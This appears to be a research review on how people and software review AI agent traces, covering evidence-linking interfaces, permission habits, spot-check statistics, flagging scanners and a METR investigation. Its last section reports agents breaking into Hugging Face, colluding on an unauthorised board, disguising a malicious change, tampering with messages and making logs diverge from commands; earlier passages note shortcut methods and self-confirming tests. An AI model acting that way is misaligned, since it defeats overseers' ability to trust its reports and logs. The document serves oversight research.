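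The flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, also had the lowest accuracy on wrong answers. This fits the explanation, although the different questions could have produced the same pattern.

Visible evidence persuaded people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the information they would have relied on. Seeing a source for every claim reassures even people who haven't compared the claims with their sources. Some participants didn't open every screenshot behind a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

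### Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace

The third study put the specification and the trace on one screen. An overview showed how many requirements the agent had met and how many assumptions it had made. A green check mark meant that the agent had completed a requirement, a yellow question mark that it had not found enough information, and a red cross that the information contradicted the requirement. Each entry had icons for the passages, screenshots or code it was based on. Clicking an icon scrolled the trace to the relevant part and highlighted it, and clicking a highlighted passage took the reader back to the requirement.

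A specification for the invoice run might look like this:

| Entry | Mark | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: find invoices more than two years old | Green check | Step 140, the command |
| Requirement: move them to the archive | Green check | Step 140, the 212 renamed files |
| Assumption: a file's modification date is the invoice's date | None | The condition `-mtime +730` |

The third row would help the reviewer because it states what the command only implies, so somebody who has never heard of `-mtime` can see that it may be false. One participant made a similar point about a question on dog breeds, where a reviewer would have had to read a lot of the ordinary trace to find out which breed the agent had chosen.

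Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared this interface with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. The study varied the order of the displays and the questions assigned to them, which removes the main weakness of the second study.

The researchers compared the displays using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

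| Measure | Ordinary display | Linked specification | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

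The first four intervals include zero. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so it is unclear from this study whether the new display helps people judge answers. The time savings are also uncertain, including the 41 seconds saved when participants caught a wrong answer, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues present as the main benefit.

The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from participants mistakenly rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more wrong ones. Each display received 48 judgements, of which 35 (73%) were correct with the ordinary display and 37 (77%) with the new one. Participants apparently caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two performed the same for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

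Only the last interval excludes zero, and barely. It is based on 11 judgements per display, some probably from the same people, and is one of nine intervals the researchers calculated. If the display had no effect and the nine intervals were independent, the chance that at least one would exclude zero would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The intervals overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the rise in confidence needs confirmation from another study.

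If the rise is real, it matters because participants' doubt became less useful as a signal to check an answer again. With the ordinary display, participants rated their confidence at 5.05 when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they wrongly accepted one. With the linked specification, the ratings were 4.71 and 4.82, so doubt would not have helped them notice which answers they had wrongly accepted.

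### What a green check mark certifies

The researchers wrote the annotations from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the specification showed a green check mark. A real system that relied on the agent's account would have the same weakness.

In the invoice run, the first check mark would look like the result of an inspection, but it would mean only that the agent believed it had found the old invoices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a column of such marks may help explain why people felt more confident. One participant complained that the system seemed completely sure of every requirement it had ticked.

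Links help only if the reader follows them and makes the comparison. One participant in the third study expected to check only some of the requirements because there were so many, but still be glad to have the rest. Many people checked the parts where a mistake would be easy to recognise, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. With the aquarium passes, such a reader would confirm the multiplication and overlook the guessed price.

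Even a careful reader can't follow a link to something the agent didn't find. In one task, the agent had to identify the members of Apple's board who had not held top executive posts when they joined it. The agent named one person, but the correct answer had three. Checking the evidence for that one person would reveal no error. Another participant said it was possible to check certain facts but not whether the search was complete.

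Listing assumptions partly addresses this, because each one points to another path the agent could have taken. But an assumption appears only if whoever writes the list recognises it. In these studies, researchers wrote the lists and could take time over each run. A language model writing the list might treat a file's date as the invoice's date, as the agent did, and leave out the crucial assumption. Two participants became suspicious when a list had few or no assumptions, which is sensible because almost every task leaves something unstated.

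Other features of the third study could have made the difference between the displays look smaller than it is. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which works equally well with any display. They also had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, with a timer that turned red, and they spent part of that time getting used to an interface that half of them found hard to learn. With practice, they might have benefited more. But all of them worked for one technology firm and had used agents before, so less experienced users might find the interface even harder.

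### Evidence pages extracted by a model

A later experiment tested software-generated annotations. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that selects the web pages an agent relied on for its answer and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same search terms and filters. The system highlights the relevant parts in red. Because the pages are live, a user who spots a wrong filter can correct it there and see the new results.

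To find out how much of a trace matters for checking an answer, two of the researchers first labelled 96 traces by hand, which took about 20 hours. The agents took an average of 12 steps, of which only three were evidence for the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling, loading and abandoned searches.

A language model then tried to select the same pages. It selected 227, including about 182 of the 211 that people had chosen. Of the passages it highlighted, 84% were visible on the page and relevant to the answer. Some of the others came from the model's own reasoning, which it had mistaken for text on the page.

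Fourteen people then checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They checked four with HANSEL and four with a chat window that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. The full list of steps was available with both. Participants had to submit the correct answer, not just notice that the agent was wrong.

| | Answer and source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
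| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time for correct responses | 168 s | 130 s |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saved and the rise in confidence were both statistically significant (both p < 0.001), but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.29). On the wrong answers, the difference was 19 correct responses out of 28 instead of 17.

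Screen recordings suggest that people were faster with HANSEL because they had less need to repeat the agent's searches. With source links, they often did so in their own browser, sometimes filter by filter. With HANSEL, they looked at the evidence pages first in almost every trial, and they never left the interface in half of the trials they got right. The highlights also made some errors easy to see. In one task, the agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the page showed the wrong place name in the search box.

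However, Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants only checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were right. Participants also knew that a researcher was watching and that they were supposed to submit correct answers. People at home might check less and end up with the same high confidence.

Combining the third study with this one gives a slightly more stable estimate. People dealt correctly with 32 of 52 wrong answers when they had linked evidence and 30 of 52 when they didn't. The two experiments used different tasks and standards, so the total is rough, but it gives little sign of a large improvement. Confidence was higher with linked evidence in both experiments, which makes that finding more credible than one experiment alone would, although HANSEL's figure covers right and wrong responses together.

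### Starting from the claim, or from the evidence

Other recent systems divide an answer into separate claims and link each one to its support. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers about scientific papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and lists claims from the papers that the answer leaves out.

In a test of the PaperTrail interface, 26 NASA researchers and engineers used it to check and edit drafts that a model had written. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary source citations (3.68 against 4.22 out of 7), but they didn't edit the drafts more. The average similarity to the original draft was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means no changes. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. The experiment didn't measure whether their edits removed errors, so it's unclear whether the links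 improved their judgement.

More evidence made people warier in this case but surer in the other two experiments. Trust in a model is a different measure from confidence in one's own answer, though, and confidence didn't change significantly with PaperTrail. The displays also differ. PaperTrail draws attention to missing support, while HANSEL shows the pages that led to the answer. Showing gaps may provoke more doubt, but the NASA experiment suggests that doubt alone doesn't make busy people do more work.

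*EvidenceLens* (2026), which arranges claims and evidence about financial reports in a grid, proposes a test that could separate the benefit of splitting an answer into claims from the benefit of linking those claims to evidence. The existing experiments can't do this. Some participants would see only the answer, others would also see citations or a list of claims, and the rest would see the whole grid. Researchers would count how many unsupported claims each group found.

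These links also depend on what the agent records during its run. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) criticises current research agents for not storing the connections between their claims, sources and reasoning. It points to PROV, a web standard for recording where information came from, which would let a reviewer look up which sources support a given claim. If the agent doesn't store these connections, a second model has to reconstruct them after the run, as HANSEL's does, and may get them wrong.

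Links from claims to evidence leave out too much when an agent takes actions as well as answering questions. HANSEL's model looks for pages that contributed to the final answer and ignores abandoned plans. If an agent opened a confidential file during an abandoned search, the evidence would omit the file because it was irrelevant to the answer. The evidence would also omit the deletion of 30 files before the archiving if the agent's report made no claim about it.

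A display could instead list every step that no claim in the report covers, much as PaperTrail lists omitted claims. In a typical coding session, that would be about 55 of the 59 steps, most of them harmless file reads and searches. The reviewer would still have to decide which steps to open.

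## Choosing which steps to read

A typical coding session has 59 steps, and anyone who reads only some of them has to choose which. Developers already have ways to choose, several of which involve reading almost none of the trace.

### What developers check and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. They found four forms of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then work out a plan with the agent, may watch while it works, and review what it produced afterwards.

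The developers rarely watched the agent during a run. Many had divided their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so there was little to see. When they suspected trouble during a run, it was often because of an indirect sign, such as the run taking unusually long. One developer had noticed that after half an hour to an hour the agent started doing things nobody had asked for.

Reviewing was harder. Developers found it slow to read code they hadn't written, and each time the agent fixed a problem they felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed something else. They coped with four shortcuts:

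| Shortcut | What it saves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as an account of its work | Reading the steps | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Reading the code | No test covers the error |
| Skim summaries, file lists or function names | Reading closely | The error is in a detail |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject | The agent is wrong and the reviewer can't tell |

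The first is the hardest to defend, because agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps in the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined.

The second depends on who writes the tests. Suppose the invoice agent tests its own work by checking that no file last modified more than 730 days ago is still in the folder. The test passes because it repeats the command's mistake. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests, and then nobody would need to look at the code. That would be reasonable if the tests covered everything that mattered, but the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the supplied checks.

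Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. This helps if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but much less if the instruction is ambiguous and both are likely to misread it in the same way.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They interviewed experienced people with small tasks, so the interviews are a poor guide to how others handle runs that last several hours.

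In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copies data between Excel files. All four concentrated while the agent was planning. Once it started writing and running code, two looked away from the screen. Another looked at the results and made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end, the engineers checked the Excel file and mostly ignored the code.

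In a questionnaire immediately afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first one did. A competent reviewer might forget the number of functions. Not knowing what a function does is more serious, although the script did produce the correct file. The study shows that engineers can accept code they don't understand, but with four people and one task, it can't show how often this causes harm.

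### Skimming requests for permission

Some people skim approval requests or approve them by default, even though each request presents only one step. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. The survey let respondents choose several answers. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default.

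About 77% of respondents said they look harder at a request when the agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when the request is unexpected. The first rule is easy to follow because the action is stated in the request, but the second works only if the person has read enough to notice that something is odd.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But it means that someone who approves everything will usually be right and so will rarely be corrected.

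People have similar habits with finished work. In the survey, 74% said they review the agent's changes by hand and 67% said they check its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. But 42% sometimes stop reading the reasoning early or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee with three hours until a deadline said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

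These habits are self-reported, so respondents may have overstated how carefully they read. 58% also wanted a permanent log or similar record. Someone can want a log and still skip most of it, since it may be essential after something goes wrong.

### A correct answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across all flies.

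The agent used one fly's data for the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers at first believed the agent had succeeded, and discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

Suppose three flies move at 10, 20 and 30 millimetres a second, and an agent reports the second fly's speed as the average. Its answer of 20 is correct. If the third fly moves at 60 in the next recording, the average rises to 30, but the agent's method still gives 20. A reviewer who checked only the first answer would have approved a method that fails on the second recording.

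The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also used quick checks that worked well for particular errors. In a task about leg movements, he plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't follow this pattern, he can see in seconds that something is wrong with the data, without reading any steps.

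The same plot would not reveal a subtler fault, because the lines would still alternate. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting the numbering can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video, and the code will still run without errors.

A reviewer can sensibly skip most of a trace when only the result matters, a separate check covers what could be wrong with it, and mistakes are easy to undo. A rough prototype for a demonstration often meets these conditions. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues let agents work freely on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system.

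Skipping steps is much harder to justify when the reviewer has to judge the method as well as the result, as in science. It is also risky when the reviewer is checking whether the agent stayed within its permissions. Restricting the agent's access beforehand can make some of that reading unnecessary. For example, a reviewer doesn't need to check whether the agent opened the personnel files if it had no access to them.

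### The arithmetic of spot checks

Some reviewers read a few steps and hope to come across any problem. If a trace has n steps, k of them are bad, and the reviewer reads m at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad step is:

1 − C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps from n. The fraction is the chance that every step the reviewer chooses is good. If only one step is bad, the formula simplifies to m ÷ n.

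| Steps in the trace | Bad steps | Steps read | Chance of seeing a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 10 | 17% |
| 59 | 3 | 10 | 43% |
| 59 | 1 | 54 | 92% |
| 300 | 1 | 10 | 3% |

A reviewer has to read 54 of the 59 steps in the typical session to have at least a 90% chance of seeing a single bad step, so they can skip only five.

If reviewers recognise only 40% of the bad steps they read, roughly the rate at which programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* recognised silent defects, the 17% falls to 7%. Random selection probably makes bad steps even harder to recognise, because it separates each step from the others needed to understand it.

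Random samples are much better for estimating how often an agent's runs go wrong. To show that fewer than 5% of traces contain a certain kind of flaw, reviewers who notice 80% of such flaws need to read about 75 complete traces and find none, according to a calculation by Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*.

If 5% of traces were flawed and a reader had an 80% chance of spotting the flaw in a flawed trace, the reader would find a flaw in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of traces on average. The chance of finding nothing in 75 traces would be 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. A company that runs an agent on the same job every night could use this method to decide how much to trust the agent. But finding nothing in 75 traces would not show that tonight's run is sound. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and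 that someone reads each trace in full.

### Reading irreversible steps first

A reviewer can do better than random selection by starting with steps that are hard to reverse, because these are the most likely to cause lasting damage. Suppose two of the 59 steps are irreversible. A reviewer who reads ten steps in total can read both and choose the other eight at random from the remaining 57. They are certain to see any error in an irreversible step, and their chance of seeing a single error elsewhere falls only from 17% to 14%.

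Reading the irreversible steps first is most valuable before the agent acts. After a run, the reviewer can't restore a permanently deleted table, but may still be able to limit the consequences of some errors, for instance by warning the person who received the wrong email. The reviewer can still correct errors in reversible steps, so after checking the irreversible ones, they have good reason to continue with changes that other people are about to rely on.

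The reviewer also needs a reliable list of irreversible steps. Command names are only a rough guide, since deleting a temporary folder does no harm and a deleted file with a backup may take only a few minutes to restore. A search for deletion commands would also miss an email or a payment. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests state whether the user can undo the action, and how. The software would need to know about backups to do this correctly, and wrongly telling the user that an action can be undone could be worse than saying nothing.

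### From a question to a flagged step

Software can read every step and flag some for a person to read. It may apply a fixed rule or ask a language model a question about the trace.

A rule flags steps whose text matches a pattern. For the invoice run, a rule could flag every command that contains `mv`, which moves files. It would always find step 140, but it would also flag correct moves. A reviewer could instead ask a model a question that may be closer to what they want to know, such as "Did the agent choose files in a way that differs from the instruction?" The model could compare the command with the instruction and explain the difference, but it might make the same mistake as the agent.

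Inspect Scout, a free tool built by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with Meridian Labs, supports both methods. Each rule or question is called a scanner. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives examples of the first two below, and *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes the third.

| Scanner | How it works | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Command not found | Searches tool results for a text pattern | The message, the missing command and the tool |
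| Refusal | A model reads the whole trace | Whether the agent refused, partly or completely, and an explanation that can cite message numbers |
| Reasoning consistency | A model compares the agent's reasoning with its answer | A label, a confidence rating and a brief justification |

UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the process in seven stages. The reviewer starts with a broad question, organises the traces and reads a few by hand. They then narrow the question to something a trace can show and write a scanner for it. Before using the results, they check a sample against the judgement of one or more people. The sample should include traces the scanner did not flag, because checking only flagged traces would catch its false alarms but not what it missed.

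Users of Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, start by describing in ordinary language the behaviour they want to find. They refine the description in a chat until it becomes a rubric, a set of criteria for deciding whether a trace contains that behaviour. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, points out that even people find it hard to agree on definitions, so experts may need to check the rubric too.

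A model then applies the rubric to each trace separately, and another step can group the results. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the first step checks whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and the second sorts those attempts by cause. A developer with 500 failed runs could learn this way that most have the same broken folder name, which might not be clear from reading ten of them.

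The reviewer still has to get from a conclusion back to the trace. Transluce's *Docent Agent* recommends using the analysis plan as an audit trail, but warns that each step can cite only the material passed directly into it. If the last step receives only summaries, it can cite only those summaries, and the reviewer has to go back through the earlier steps to find the agent's commands.

A label may also not match what happened. *Transect* (2026), a system that uses Inspect Scout's components to build reports on long runs, labels each subagent according to the instructions it received, so a subagent labelled "testing" may have spent its time editing files. Such labels help a reader navigate a long run, but they are poor evidence of what the agent did.

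### How accurate the flags are

Two 2025 benchmarks, TRAIL and Who&When, tested whether language models could find the step in a trace where an agent went wrong, and the models usually failed. Those results are too old to show what current models can do, but they show that locating an error is a separate skill from noticing that a run has failed.

In more recent work on a related task, Mohl and colleagues built scanners to find flaws in the tests that researchers use to evaluate agents, such as a broken tool or an answer left where the agent could read it. People graded 742 traces to check the scanners, which ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used tests, including some that random human checks would probably have missed. But the scanners also missed some cases, and their accuracy varied substantially with the test, the type of flaw and the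 model.

The experiment is limited in two ways as evidence about reviewing agents. The scanners checked traces for flaws in the test, which are easier to define in advance than unexpected mistakes by the agent. The people who graded the traces could also see the scanners' output. This helped them find flaws they might have missed, but it may also have made them more likely to agree with the scanners, which would make the scanners look more accurate.

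A scanner that works well on one kind of run may therefore fail on another, and so may a general-purpose model judge, such as the lenient one that checked self-reports.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms when bad steps are rare. Suppose that 1% of steps are bad, and that the scanner flags 90% of the bad steps and 5% of the good ones. These rates are invented. In 10,000 steps, the result is:

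| | Bad steps | Good steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (about 15%) are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 times as many good steps as bad ones.

This scanner would still be very useful. At half a minute per step, reading everything would take 83 hours, while reading the flagged steps would take about five. A flagged step is also 15 times as likely to be bad as a step chosen at random.

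The usefulness of flagging steps depends on the reviewer taking the last flag as seriously as the first. On average, reviewers dismiss five or six false alarms for each real problem, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests already report becoming less careful. If only 0.1% of steps were bad, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct, and a reviewer might dismiss 50 in a row.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few bad steps. If the scanner flagged 1% of good steps instead of 5%, the share of its flags that are right would rise from 15% to almost half. Catching every bad step while still flagging 5% of good ones would raise that share only to 17%. Developers can reduce false alarms by giving the scanner a narrower question, but it may then miss more kinds of error.

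The scanner misses ten bad steps. Any one unflagged step has only about a 0.1% chance of being bad, so a reviewer has good reason to skip it. But across thousands of steps some errors will remain, and they may also be the hardest for a person to see. A command that runs cleanly and matches the agent's explanation gives a scanner little to detect.

### How investigators read the record of 1,200 agents

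In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes how outside investigators tried to read the record.

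Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 traces, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A person reading at an ordinary speed would need 70 hours to read a trace of a million words.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents, which often managed groups of subagents, looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. This output was also too long for the investigators to read.

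The reviewers also had to check that the traces covered the right agents. OpenAI first supplied about 285 traces, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that helped in ways nobody thought to search for. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 traces, some of which were in the first set, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

To test this larger collection, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and searched for the action that produced each one. A sample of 100 is large enough for this question because if a fifth of the messages had come from agents outside the collection, about 20 would have had no match. The investigators concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many traces had small gaps, the record contained only a bit over 90% of that activity.

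The traces also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and compared their method with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They needed the times to work out which agent acted first, which matters when agents copy and instruct one another.

Checking the analysis agents was harder. A short passage was difficult to interpret without a lot of context, so the investigators often had to accept what the agents reported. Some of the errors they caught were large. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of traces.

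METR also found that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and the analysis agent's account did not make the deception clear. A reviewer who read only that account would have thought the agent's behavior less serious than the trace showed. Errors like this are especially hard to find with spot checks, because the individual facts may be correct.

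The investigators could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. They found that some agents had tried to edit or delete messages. They found no case where one succeeded, but could not rule it out. They also noticed no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. About 5% of the agents in the attack used the same model.

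The traces were not completely reliable either. In roughly 7% of them, the log in places showed a different command from the one the agent had arranged to run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably higher, because the model they used to search for cases missed some that they found in other ways. Comparing an agent's report with its log is a good check only if the agent can't interfere with the log.

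METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without the agents. The investigators are therefore less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.
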